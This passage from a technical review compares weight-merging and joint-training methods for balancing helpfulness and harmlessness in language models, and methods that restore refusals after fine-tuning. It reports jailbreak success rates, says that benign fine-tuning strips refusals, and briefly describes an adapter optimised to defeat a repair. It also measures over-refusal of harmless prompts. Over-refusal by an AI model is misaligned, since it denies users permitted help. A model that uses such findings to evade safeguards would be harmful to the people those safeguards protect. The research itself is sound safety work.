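The researchers compared this method, called Preference Vector, with a rewarded soup and three joint methods: Safe-RLHF, BFPO and a "safe-first" rule. Safe-RLHF uses reinforcement learning to maximize a helpfulness reward while keeping a harm score below a limit. BFPO and the safe-first rule are versions of DPO that combine the helpfulness and harm labels into one preference. The safe-first rule ranks the more helpful answer higher if both are safe, and the less harmful one higher otherwise. Safe-RLHF and the soup used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common RLHF algorithm.

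The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from reward models and have no fixed scale, so only the differences between rows are informative.

| Method | Goals combined | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Benign questions refused | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | In training | PPO | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% | 19 |
| Rewarded soup | In the weights | PPO | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% | 31 |
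| BFPO | In training | DPO | 0.74 | −1.59 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Safe-first | In training | DPO | 0.72 | −0.45 | 6.7% | 1 |
| Preference Vector | In the weights | DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% | 4 |

Compared with Safe-RLHF, Preference Vector was more helpful, refused half as many benign questions and took about a fifth of the time, but it was clearly less harmless. Safe-RLHF used PPO and Preference Vector used DPO, so the methods differ in their training algorithm as well as in whether they combine the goals during training or afterwards, by merging weights.

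The two PPO methods had similar harmlessness scores and refusal rates, but merging took 12 hours longer. So most of the difference between Preference Vector and Safe-RLHF in harmlessness, refusals and time probably comes from using DPO instead of PPO. Among the DPO methods, merging scored much higher on helpfulness and harmlessness, though it refused more benign questions and took four times as long. This DPO comparison is the study's best evidence for merging, and the ranking was the same for Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B.

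The DPO comparison isn't entirely fair, because Preference Vector moves the weights further from the SFT model. It adds two full differences, each between models that moved in roughly opposite directions. A scaling coefficient above 1 would also lengthen a jointly trained model's task vector, but the joint baselines did not include this. Some of Preference Vector's advantage may come from the size of the weight change. The main results also come from single training runs.

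The refusal test used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Most of these questions don't look dangerous, so a 10.1% refusal rate is fairly high. The rate would probably be higher on over-refusal tests, which use prompts that look risky.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

The reward models in this study were trained on the training split of PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset also used to train the assistants, and then scored answers to its test prompts. Good scores may therefore partly reflect how well a method fits that dataset's standards of helpfulness and harmlessness. Liang and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade answers from 1 to 10 on prompts from several datasets. The Llama 3.1 model with preference vectors received 6.09 for helpfulness and 8.04 for harmlessness, while Safe-RLHF received 5.94 and 8.44. These grades give the same ranking as the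 reward models, but the differences look small.

With Mistral 7B, the reward model scored Preference Vector higher than Safe-RLHF on harmlessness (2.47 against 1.69), but GPT-4o scored it lower (7.36 against 8.47).

Reward models have trouble combining the same two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained on both did not consistently match models trained on one. Training on harmlessness alone even outperformed training on helpfulness alone on some difficult helpfulness tests, including those for factual accuracy and precise instruction following, so a score labelled "helpfulness" can miss much of what makes an answer useful.

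Student volunteers in computer science and engineering also ranked four models' answers to 50 helpfulness questions and 50 harmlessness questions, without knowing which model had written which answer. An average model would win 50% of its comparisons. On helpfulness, Preference Vector won 77.5%, BFPO 52.3%, the soup 38.4% and Safe-RLHF 31.8%. On harmlessness, the soup won 58.6%, Safe-RLHF 55.0%, Preference Vector 52.2% and BFPO 34.1%. The sample is small, but it supports the main pattern, in which Preference Vector has a large advantage in helpfulness and no advantage in harmlessness over the PPO methods.

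### What subtracting the opposite model adds

Training the unhelpful and harmful models doubles the number of training runs. To test whether these models improve the result, Liang and colleagues added only the task vectors of the helpful and harmless models. For Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness fell from 2.00 to 1.45 and harmlessness from 3.25 to 1.27. Harmlessness also fell in the other two models, while helpfulness fell substantially in Mistral and hardly at all in the smaller Llama.

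Subtraction cancels changes that opposed training runs have in common and also makes the step longer, and either effect could explain the improvement. The task vectors of the helpful and unhelpful Llama 3.1 models had a cosine similarity of −0.71. If they were equally long, their difference would be about 1.85 times as long as either. The ablation does not compare vectors of equal length, so it can't separate the two effects. If length explains most of the improvement, a developer could skip training the opposite models and use a larger coefficient instead.

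When the researchers raised both coefficients together, the combined results were best with the coefficients near 1. Scores changed smoothly between −1 and 1, and negative coefficients made the model less helpful or less harmless. Accuracy on a test of everyday knowledge held up over a reasonable range of coefficients.

The subtraction worked badly with models trained by PPO. The resulting Llama 3.1 model scored 2.47 for helpfulness and 5.93 for harmlessness, both higher than with DPO, but it refused 69.8% of the benign questions. The other two models refused 70.7% and 82.5%.

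The PPO vectors were also unstable. When Liang and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, the helpfulness vectors from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 with DPO but 0.257 with PPO. The PPO harmlessness vectors averaged 0.208.

The individual PPO runs were much more consistent than this. Task vectors from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.925 for the helpful models and 0.874 for the unhelpful ones. Together, these results suggest that the helpful and unhelpful runs changed the weights in largely the same way, so subtraction removed most of the repeatable change and left mostly noise. The contrastive method depends on opposed training runs changing the weights in different directions, which swapping the labels does not ensure.

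### Adding a third and fourth preference

A developer who trains jointly has to train again to add a preference, while one who uses preference vectors only has to train one more pair of models and add the difference between their weights. Liang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.2 3B with two more preferences, one for psychologically supportive answers and one for honesty about the limits of the model's knowledge.

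| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Support | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| The same, with support | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| The same, with honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

All four scores ended above those of the SFT model, so the vectors did not erase one another's effects. However, adding both the honesty and support vectors lowered harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67. The honesty vector alone raised helpfulness to 2.27, but that gain disappeared when the support vector was also added. Without the honesty vector, the support vector lowered honesty slightly below its starting score. A measure of overlap between the vectors' strongest directions rose from 0.41 with two vectors to 2.33 with four, which is consistent with the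 growing losses.

The helpfulness and harmlessness vectors interfered little with each other, perhaps partly because both sets of labels come from the same dataset. When the more helpful answer is also the safer one, both training runs use the same preferred answer. The vectors' cosine similarity was 0.34 to 0.40 across the three models, so they point partly in the same direction. Vectors trained on unrelated datasets may conflict more.

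### Merging methods that try to avoid conflict

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared 12 existing merging methods and a new one, RESM, with three ways of mixing preference data. All were meant to make models helpful, honest and harmless. They started from two models already trained as assistants, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, and sorted ten public preference datasets into five groups by the qualities their labels measure. For merging, they trained one DPO model on each group. For joint training, they trained a single DPO model on a mixture of the data. One mixture used fixed proportions, another used a reward model to select examples, and a third, Hummer, selected them with a measure of conflict between datasets.

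Plain task arithmetic adds every weight change from every model. Many newer methods first delete some of the changes:

θ_merged = θ₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ (mᵢ ⊙ τᵢ)

Here θ₀ is the starting assistant, τᵢ is the task vector of model i and wᵢ is its scaling coefficient. The mask mᵢ is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies it with the task vector entry by entry, so each zero removes the corresponding change.

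TIES keeps only the largest changes in each task vector. For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total magnitude and averages only the changes with that sign. If three models change a weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1, the positive total is larger, so TIES averages the two positive changes to get 0.3. A plain average of all three would give 0.17.

DARE deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest so that the expected total stays the same. For example, it might delete 90% of the changes and multiply the others by 10, so a change of 0.002 has a 10% chance of becoming 0.02 and otherwise becomes 0. The resulting vectors are sparse, so two of them rarely change the same weight. DARE can also be combined with the sign rule from TIES.

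TSVM works on the weight matrix of a whole layer, because deleting single entries can break up patterns that span many weights. It splits each model's change into ranked directions by singular value decomposition, keeps the strongest, and adjusts the directions from different models to make them orthogonal:

W_merged = W₀ + Σᵢ Uᵢ Sᵢ Vᵢᵀ

W₀ is the layer's original weight matrix. For model i, Vᵢ holds the input patterns, Uᵢ the matching output patterns and Sᵢ their strengths. U and V hold the orthogonal patterns closest to the original ones. This orthogonalization stops two models from using the same direction inside a layer, though orthogonal changes can still interact in a network with many layers.

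RESM makes two changes to TSVM. First, it gives each model a different influence in each layer. For each model, it adds up the sizes of the unusually large weight changes, those more than three standard deviations above the average size in their row of the matrix. It then divides each model's sum by the total for all models. If the sums for three models are 6, 3 and 1, their influences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which multiply their strengths Sᵢ. This assumes that large changes reflect what a model learned, while small ones are mostly noise from inconsistent preference labels.

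The second change is to vary the number of directions that RESM keeps:

k = d(0.2 + 0.6Ω), rounded down

Here d is the size of the layer and Ω is the share of weight changes smaller than 0.1. With d = 4,096, RESM keeps 2,048 directions if Ω is 0.5 and 3,276 if Ω is 1. Yang and colleagues trained with learning rates of at most 0.0000005, so almost every weight should have changed by far less than 0.1. Unless they rescaled the changes first, Ω would be close to 1 everywhere, and RESM would keep about 80% of the directions in every layer.

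### Three quarters of the gain came from one score

Yang and colleagues averaged each model's percentage improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the original assistant. For Llama 3, the average gain was 2.8% with plain task arithmetic, 10.2% with the best data mixture and 15.0% with RESM. RESM improved helpfulness by 1.4%, honesty by 8.8% and harmlessness by 34.7%, so harmlessness accounts for more than three quarters of its average gain.

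The harmlessness score is the average of two test scores. Salad-Bench measures how often the model responds safely to harmful requests, and OR-Bench measures how often the model answers harmless prompts that look risky. The table shows the two scores separately, in percent, and higher is better on both.

| Method | Llama: safe responses | Llama: harmless prompts answered | Llama: overall gain | Mistral: safe responses | Mistral: harmless prompts answered | Mistral: overall gain |
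|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 91.2 | 27.0 | – | 78.1 | 74.7 | – |
| Best data mixture (Hummer) | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2 | 81.9 | 75.3 | 1.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 91.4 | 28.3 | 2.8 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 0.6 |
| Rewarded soup | 90.9 | 50.1 | 9.6 | 81.4 | 72.5 | −0.2 |
| TIES | 89.1 | 29.1 | 0.5 | 82.2 | 81.1 | 1.0 |
| DARE | 91.9 | 38.8 | 6.2 | 83.8 | 71.0 | 0.6 |
| TSVM | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0 | 83.3 | 78.5 | 2.5 |
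| RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 3.4 |

In Llama 3, RESM raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 27.0% to 69.3%, while safe responses to harmful requests fell from 91.2% to 89.9%. The whole improvement in "harmlessness" therefore came from refusing fewer harmless prompts. This is useful, because the original assistant refused nearly three quarters of them, but it doesn't mean the merged model was safer. Unsafe responses rose by about 23 out of 1,817, which could be chance.

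The best data mixture gave fewer unsafe responses to harmful requests than RESM (7.9% against 10.1%), but it also answered far fewer harmless prompts, so which model is better depends on how a developer weighs the two errors. The rewarded soup is easier to compare with the mixture because both answered 50.1% of harmless prompts. The soup gave slightly more unsafe responses (9.1%), so joint training was at least as safe as averaging at that level of over-refusal.

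The case for merging is stronger for Mistral. RESM raised the share of safe responses from 78.1% to 84.3% and the share of harmless prompts answered from 74.7% to 80.3%, beating the best mixture on both. Simply refusing more or less often could not improve both scores, so RESM must have made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The original Mistral was much less safe than the original Llama, so it had more room to improve. Honesty fell slightly, from 62.2% to 61.5%, and it also fell in all the other merges.

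The overall gain has other weaknesses. The Hummer row for Llama 3 lists a harmlessness score of 73.2, but its two tests average 71.1. With the lower figure, Hummer's gain would be about 9%, which would widen RESM's lead. The helpfulness score mostly measures mathematics, coding and knowledge. Its only test of open conversation, MT-Bench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, and Yang and colleagues averaged it with seven percentages. A one-point improvement on MT-Bench therefore raises the helpfulness score by only 0.125, so how well the model talks with people hardly affects the score.

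Choosing the right data improved Llama 3 nearly as much as the best mixture did. The DPO model trained only on datasets labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness gained 9.7% without merging or the other eight datasets. On Mistral, however, training on the same data cut honesty from 62.2% to 50.6% and caused an overall loss of 2.4%. Merging several models prevented most of these losses.

RESM's own additions matter less than the choice to use singular directions. TSVM, which also uses singular directions, gained 13.0% on Llama 3. Adding only RESM's new influences raised the gain to 13.7%, adding only its new rank rule raised it to 13.6%, and adding both raised it to 15.0%.

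Yang and colleagues also compared merging with training one model on three datasets in turn. Merging again reduced refusals of harmless prompts, but it also slightly reduced the share of safe responses to harmful ones. With Llama 3, the model gave 90.6% safe responses and answered 71.6% of the harmless prompts after the last stage of sequential training, compared with 89.3% and 75.3% with RESM. With Mistral, the figures were 80.8% and 83.2% after sequential training and 79.9% and 87.7% with RESM.

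### Joint methods built for conflicting goals

Simply mixing datasets is a weak form of joint training because each example still teaches only one goal. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared merging with more specialized methods on an SFT version of Llama 3. They measured harmlessness on AdvBench, a list of plainly harmful requests, and helpfulness by how often a judge preferred the model's answers on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions.

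Harmlessness and helpfulness conflicted. The SFT model scored 46.7% for harmlessness and 50.0% for helpfulness. DPO on safety data alone raised harmlessness to 90.4% but cut helpfulness to 35.9%. DPO on helpfulness data alone raised helpfulness to 68.3% but cut harmlessness to 30.0%.

In a test with safety data and UltraFeedback, a helpfulness dataset, averaging two DPO models gave 60.4% harmlessness and 67.3% helpfulness. DPO on the mixed data gave 56.2% and 71.1%, so neither method was better on both goals. Several specialized joint methods did beat averaging on both. MODPO, which adds constraints to the DPO objective, reached 69.4% and 75.0%. MO-ODPO, another constrained method, reached 95.0% and 69.1%. RSDPO-W, which chooses its training pairs by sampling many answers, reached 94.0% and 70.1%.

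Huang, Lin and colleagues' own method, MORA, did best, with 96.5% harmlessness and 79.1% helpfulness. They argue that the conflict comes largely from the prompts, because a purely harmful request leaves little room for a helpful answer. When they sampled safe answers to such requests, over 30% got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling more answers did not help. MORA therefore rewrites prompts to combine a harmful and a harmless intention, so that the best answer has to be both safe and useful. Training on these new examples gives MORA an advantage over the other methods in the comparison. A developer could also use such examples to train models for merging, but the main experiments did not test this.

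More elaborate merging methods narrowed the difference but did not close it. In a harder test with truthfulness as a third goal, averaging gave Llama 3 56.2% harmlessness and 60.0% helpfulness. TSVM gave 68.7% and 66.8%, and KnOTS, another method that aligns the models' singular directions before merging, gave 82.3% and 63.7%. *OrthAlign* (2025) describes a training method that confines each new round of preference training to directions in the weights that matter little to earlier preferences. This method reached 87.3% harmlessness and 71.6% helpfulness, and it beat all three merging methods on both goals with each of two models and two datasets. *OrthAlign* and the later paper by Huang, Lin and colleagues share authors and report identical figures for the other methods, so they count as one set of results.

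Plain DPO, applied to one goal after another, was more helpful than any of the merged models in these tests but less harmless. With Llama 3 and UltraFeedback, its final harmlessness score was 52.7%, far below the 90.4% that safety training alone reached in the earlier experiment. Training on helpfulness and truthfulness after safety probably undid much of the safety training. Merging avoids this problem because each model is trained separately. Joint methods that protect earlier preferences also avoid it.

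Neither paper's main results include an over-refusal test. The helpfulness scores show that the models don't refuse everything, but AlpacaEval consists of ordinary instructions, so a model could do well on it and still refuse harmless prompts that look risky. The jointly trained models scored 94% or more on harmlessness, but they may also over-refuse, as the PPO models did in Liang and colleagues' test. Song and Zheng recommend checking merged models with several kinds of evaluation, including adversarial tests, and jointly trained models need the same checks.

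### When merging saves training time

On eight H100 GPUs, Liang and colleagues needed four hours to train the models for two preference vectors, while joint DPO took one hour. Merging is therefore slower for a developer who wants a single assistant with a fixed balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. It saves time when the developer wants more than four different balances, because changing the coefficients takes seconds, while joint DPO takes another hour for each balance. Rame and colleagues found a similar advantage for their soups, which needed only two training runs to cover all possible balances between two rewards. Joint training needed many more than two runs to match the soups' average performance across those balances.

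Merging reduces only the training work, because each new set of coefficients produces a different model whose answers and refusals the developer has to test. Adding a preference takes two more DPO runs instead of full retraining, but it can also shift the scores for existing preferences, so the developer has to retest all of them.

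## Restoring refusals lost in later fine-tuning

A model that refuses harmful requests can stop doing so after someone fine-tunes it for an ordinary purpose, such as solving mathematics problems or answering patients' questions, even if the new training data contains nothing harmful. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on mathematics. They then sent the models harmful requests, both plain and reworded by three jailbreak methods (ways of getting past refusals). On average, these attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat, 10.0% against the 13B version and 3.6% against Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Some of the reworded requests would probably have worked before fine-tuning too.

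Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical explanation. They split the effect of a small SFT step on the model's alignment into a pull from the new data and a "rebound" that depends on the model's own current outputs. In the simplest version of the theory, the rebound at one token position is

−p Σᵢ a(i)² + (1 − p) Σᵢ b(i)²

Here p is the probability that the answer will be aligned, a(i) is the probability of token i among aligned answers, and b(i) is its probability among the other answers. A negative rebound pushes the model away from alignment. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, always starting with the same word, while its harmful answers start with ten different words equally often. The rebound is then −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the refusals started with four different words equally often, the rebound would be only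 −0.9 × 0.25 + 0.01, or about −0.22. Varied refusals should therefore be harder to undo, though the theory covers only small steps and assumes that training examples keep influencing one another in much the same way. The theory also predicts that a model will relearn lost alignment faster than it first learned it, and the researchers observed this in safety experiments.

### Going part of the way back

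Researchers proposed several repairs in 2024, using models that are now old. The simplest needs only the model before fine-tuning and the model after it. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, took a weighted average of the two:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_ft = θ_aligned + λ(θ_ft − θ_aligned)

The second form is the original aligned model plus a shortened task vector. Farn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on four tasks and chose λ by how well the merged model did the task, without any safety data. The table gives the percentage of 330 harmful requests that each model fulfilled, according to a safety classifier, and its task scores from 0 to 1.

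| Task | Harmful, original | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, merged | Task, original | Task, fine-tuned | Task, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1.2 | 14.8 | 6.4 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Medical assistance | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Code | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Tool use | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Fine-tuning on medical conversations did by far the most damage, and the merge undid over 90% of it. The best values of λ were around 0.5 to 0.6, so shortening the task vector by roughly half removed much more than half of the damage. This is probably the same threshold effect that removed most refusals when a chat vector was halved, but here it helps the developer.

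The task scores barely changed, but the medical score measures how closely an answer resembles a doctor's reference answer, so an answer with a dangerous error could easily score well. Results also varied between models. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the merged model fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original (1.9% against 5.9%). With Gemma 2B, the rate rose from 3.0% to 7.0% after fine-tuning, and merging lowered it only to 4.6%.

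### Adding a safety vector

Interpolation weakens everything that fine-tuning taught. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tried to reverse only the loss of safety, with a method called RESTA:

θ_repaired = θ_ft + γ(θ_aligned − θ_unaligned)

The difference in brackets is the safety vector. The difference between a chat model and its base model would also include the changes that make the chat model helpful, so the researchers made θ_unaligned by fine-tuning the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. The same vector can repair many models fine-tuned from θ_aligned. The researchers used γ = 0.5 throughout.

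The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on five datasets: three of general instructions (in Chinese, Hindi and English), one of code and one of mathematics. They did this once with adapters and once by training all the weights. The table gives the average percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe.

| Test | Original | Adapter | Adapter, repaired | All weights | All weights, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
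| CatQA | 2.2 | 33.6 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5 | 18.2 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 |

HarmfulQA is the fairer test because the 100 training questions came from CatQA. On HarmfulQA, the repair returned the fully fine-tuned models to the original model's rate of unsafe answers. The repair worked less well in other languages. On a Chinese translation of CatQA, the original model gave 15.3% unsafe answers and two adapter models averaged 55.1%. The repair reduced that average to 37.8%.

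Most task scores changed little. The mathematics adapter still solved 26.4% of GSM8K problems, while the code adapter's score fell from 15.9% to 14.6%. None of the five task tests measured over-refusal, which a vector made only from harmful questions could plausibly cause.

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, subtracted a harm vector instead:

θ_repaired = θ_ft − λ · top(θ_harm − θ_aligned)

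Here θ_harm is the aligned model after fine-tuning on harmful answers, and "top" keeps the largest 10% of the weight changes and sets the others to zero. Without that trimming, the method is RESTA, because subtracting the change from aligned to harmful is the same as adding the change from harmful to aligned. A second stage steers the model's activations with a vector based on about 30 harmful questions, each with a safe and an unsafe answer.

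One of the test models was a mathematics version of Llama 2 7B Chat from Bhardwaj and colleagues. The original chat model fulfilled 19.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, and the mathematics version fulfilled 56.7%. The weight edit cut this to 20.0%, and adding steering cut it to 15.6%. The mathematics score fell by about one point. Refusals of harmless prompts in XSTest also fell, from 10.4% to 7.4%, so the repair did not simply make the model refuse more often. A coding model was much harder to repair, fulfilling 92.2% of the AdvBench requests before the repair, 62.1% after the weight edit and 51.5% after steering was added.

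These rates are not comparable with RESTA's. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the same Llama 2 chat model on a sample of requests from the same source and found 1.5% of its answers unsafe, compared with 19.8% here.

### Supplying refusals to specialist models

Many specialist models never had refusals to lose, because their developers trained them from a base model. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, proposed MergeAlign for this case:

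θ_merged = θ_base + (θ_domain − θ_base) + (θ_chat − θ_base)

This amounts to adding a chat vector to the specialist model at full strength. Thakkar and colleagues tested it on a medical and a financial version of Llama 3 8B, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the chat model. On prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, the medical model's rate of unsafe answers fell from 32.2% to 0.3% and the financial model's from 20.3% to 0.3%. On prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, the medical model's rate fell from 70.3% to 1.7% and the financial model's from 47.1% to 2.1%. Llama 3 8B Instruct's rates on the two tests were 0.7% and 1.2%.

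The average score on five medical tests hardly changed (61.4 before and 61.3 after), and neither did the financial average (74.5 and 74.1). Some individual scores changed more. The score on one test of questions about financial reports fell from 74.4 to 67.6, while the score on a test of sentiment in financial news rose from 65.6 to 74.3.

The researchers also trained the medical model directly. After DPO on 7,000 preference pairs, its answers to BeaverTails prompts were still unsafe 31.5% of the time. ORPO, a similar method that needs no reference model, reduced that to 18.5% when training an adapter and 10.5% when training all the weights. Merging did far better, but it added all of Meta's post-training, whereas the direct training was a short run on a public dataset. As with the Chinese assistants, the result mostly reflects whose training went into the vector.

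MergeAlign failed in one case, making Qwen2.5-Math 7B both worse at mathematics and less safe. It made a coding model from the same family safer with little loss of skill.

### A safety difference without harmful examples

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) made a safety difference from data that contain no harmful requests at all. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents, advice conversations and stories, based on the constitution in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. They made a second, matching set from a handbook on careful work with nothing in it about values. They trained one adapter on each set, starting from the same initial weights, and subtracted:

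ΔW = B_C A_C − B_K A_K

Each adapter is a product of two small matrices, B and A. The subscript C marks the constitution and K the control handbook. The subtraction should cancel the effects common to both sets, as in contrastive weight steering. The researchers trained the adapters on a base model, then added ΔW, scaled by a strength α, to the instruct version of the same model.

The control adapter alone made the instruct models easier to attack, another recent example of harmless data weakening refusals. In Qwen3.5 4B, the constitution adapter raised the rate at which the model resisted multi-turn attacks by about 15 percentage points, and the difference raised it by about 30. However, refusals of harmless prompts also rose by 10 to 18 points, and scores in coding and tool use fell. Lowering α reduces both the protection and the over-refusal. Lowet and Kurzeja added their adapters to intact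 instruct models, so the experiment does not show how well the difference would repair a model damaged by later fine-tuning.

### Learning a separate correction for each adapter

Interpolation shortens each model's own task vector, but the other methods apply the same weight difference to every model that needs repair. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether that can work for the many adapters that people publish online. Someone who downloads a medical adapter usually has neither its training data nor a safety dataset. The researchers' method, neural weight translation, uses a second neural network to rewrite the adapter:

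1. For one base model, train about 80 adapters on datasets from eight fields, such as medicine, law and chemistry. Train a second version of each with safety examples mixed in.
2. Train a translator network that takes in the weights of an unsafe adapter and puts out weights close to those of its safe partner.
3. Run the translator on a new adapter, with no further training and no data.

The experiments covered seven base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. These models had no refusals of their own, so the translator, like MergeAlign, adds refusals that the adapter could have had rather than restoring lost ones. The translator cut the average attack success rate across the models from about 70% to about 13%. Adapters trained with safety examples from the start averaged 1.4% on the same kind of prompts.

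The repaired adapters also scored about 88% on a measure of retained domain knowledge. The score reflects how closely their answers match those of the unrepaired adapters in wording and meaning, so it doesn't show how many facts they still get right. When a judge model checked answers against the correct ones, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the adapters trained with safety examples.

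Arazzi and colleagues also used the pairs of adapters to measure directly what a repair has to change. For each field, they subtracted the unsafe adapter's weight update from the safe one's, then compared these corrections between fields. In Qwen2.5 7B, the corrections were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028, compared with 0.207 between an unsafe adapter and its own safe partner. They conclude that no single fixed direction can make every adapter safe.

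The conclusion goes further than the measurement allows. As with the vectors for honesty and justice, only repeating the training within one field would show how much of the low cosine is due to chance. A change can also work despite a low cosine with the measured correction. The changes made by one of the researchers' own translators had a cosine of only 0.10 with the measured corrections, but the translator still cut attack success in Qwen2.5 7B from 73.4% to 34.1%, according to one safety classifier.

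The fixed-direction methods that Arazzi and colleagues tested did poorly. Two of them, given instruction-tuned models, cut attack success only from 54.1% to 46.8% and 43.6%. But these methods prune or shrink parts of an adapter, and the comparison did not include RESTA's approach of adding a safety vector. RESTA also starts from a model that already had refusals, where the fine-tuning runs may have done similar damage.

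### The degenerate solution

A translator is trained to output weights close to those of safe adapters. It can do this without repairing anything, by returning almost the same safe adapter for every input, which Arazzi and colleagues call a degenerate solution. Attack success falls, but a medical adapter and a legal adapter come out nearly identical, and both lose their expertise.

They detected it by comparing updates from different fields. The unsafe adapters had an average cosine of 0.034 with one another, and the safe ones 0.085. Adapters changed slightly by one translator averaged 0.083, almost the same as real safe adapters. Those changed heavily by a second translator averaged 0.909. On average, the second translator kept 67.0% of domain knowledge by the similarity measure and lowered answer accuracy by 23 points, partly through over-refusal.

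Training with squared error probably encourages this failure. When a network cannot predict which correction an adapter needs, it minimizes its expected error by outputting the average of all the safe adapters in its training data.

The final method mixes the two translators separately for each weight matrix W of the adapter:

W_repaired = (1 − g)T_small(W) + gT_large(W)

A small network computes g, which is between 0 and 1, from simple statistics such as the size and variance of the weights. In Qwen2.5 7B, g was higher where the safe adapter differed more from the unsafe one, but its average for each type of matrix stayed between 0.18 and 0.30, so the collapsing translator had limited influence.

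The method transferred fairly well to new fields. Leaving a field out of the translator's training raised attack success there by 0.7 to 6.7 percentage points, according to one classifier. The method helped much less with 14 adapters downloaded from a public site, where the share of coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, 207 answers changed from harmful to safe and 61 changed from safe to harmful. A publisher who has the translator can also defeat the method. The researchers optimised one adapter to be unsafe after translation, and it then answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% when they translated the same adapter without the attack.

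### Whether safety has its own place in the weights

Many repairs are based on the assumption that safety occupies a subspace, a limited set of directions in the weights that a developer can find once and then protect. Others are based on the assumption that it lies in particular neurons or layers. If either assumption is correct, fine-tuning could change everything else without affecting safety.

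Kim and colleagues froze the 10% of weights in each layer that most affected Llama 2 7B Chat's loss on examples of refusals, then fine-tuned the model on mathematics. Average attack success was 9.2%, compared with 20.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 41.2% to 40.4%. In earlier experiments by Kasliwal and colleagues, editing less than 5% of a model's weights strengthened refusals nearly as much as editing all of them. Both results suggest that some weights matter more for refusals than others.

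*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* takes the opposite view. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of this line of work, analyses of weights and activations found that the directions involved in safety overlap substantially with those involved in usefulness. If so, protecting the safety directions would also block ordinary learning. AsFT, a method that holds fine-tuning close to a direction associated with alignment, seems to have preserved safety in Llama 2 7B Chat by preventing the model from learning the fine-tuning task. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it cut attack success to 5.3%, but accuracy on GSM8K was only 19.7%, below the 22.7% that Bhardwaj and colleagues had measured for the same model before any fine-tuning. With Qwen2.5 7B, however, AsFT did not reduce accuracy.

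Kim and colleagues accept that safety is spread over many individual weights, so in their own method, WSR-Tune, they look for coordinates in which it is more concentrated. For each layer, they collect the inputs that harmful prompts and refusals produce, and find the directions U in which these inputs vary most. They rewrite the layer's weights as W̃ = WU, freeze the entries of W̃ that matter most for refusals, and train the others. Attack success on Llama 2 7B Chat was 6.9% with 10% of the entries frozen and 6.8% with only 1% frozen, so safety was evidently quite concentrated in these coordinates. But freezing the right weights in the original coordinates had already produced 11.6 points of the 13.9-point improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

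The evidence for special safety layers is mixed too. Shin and Hwang found that swapping whole layers between models carried some refusals into other languages. In neural weight translation, though, the strength of the correction had almost no correlation with a layer's depth (−0.09), but such a correlation would not detect a concentration in the middle layers.

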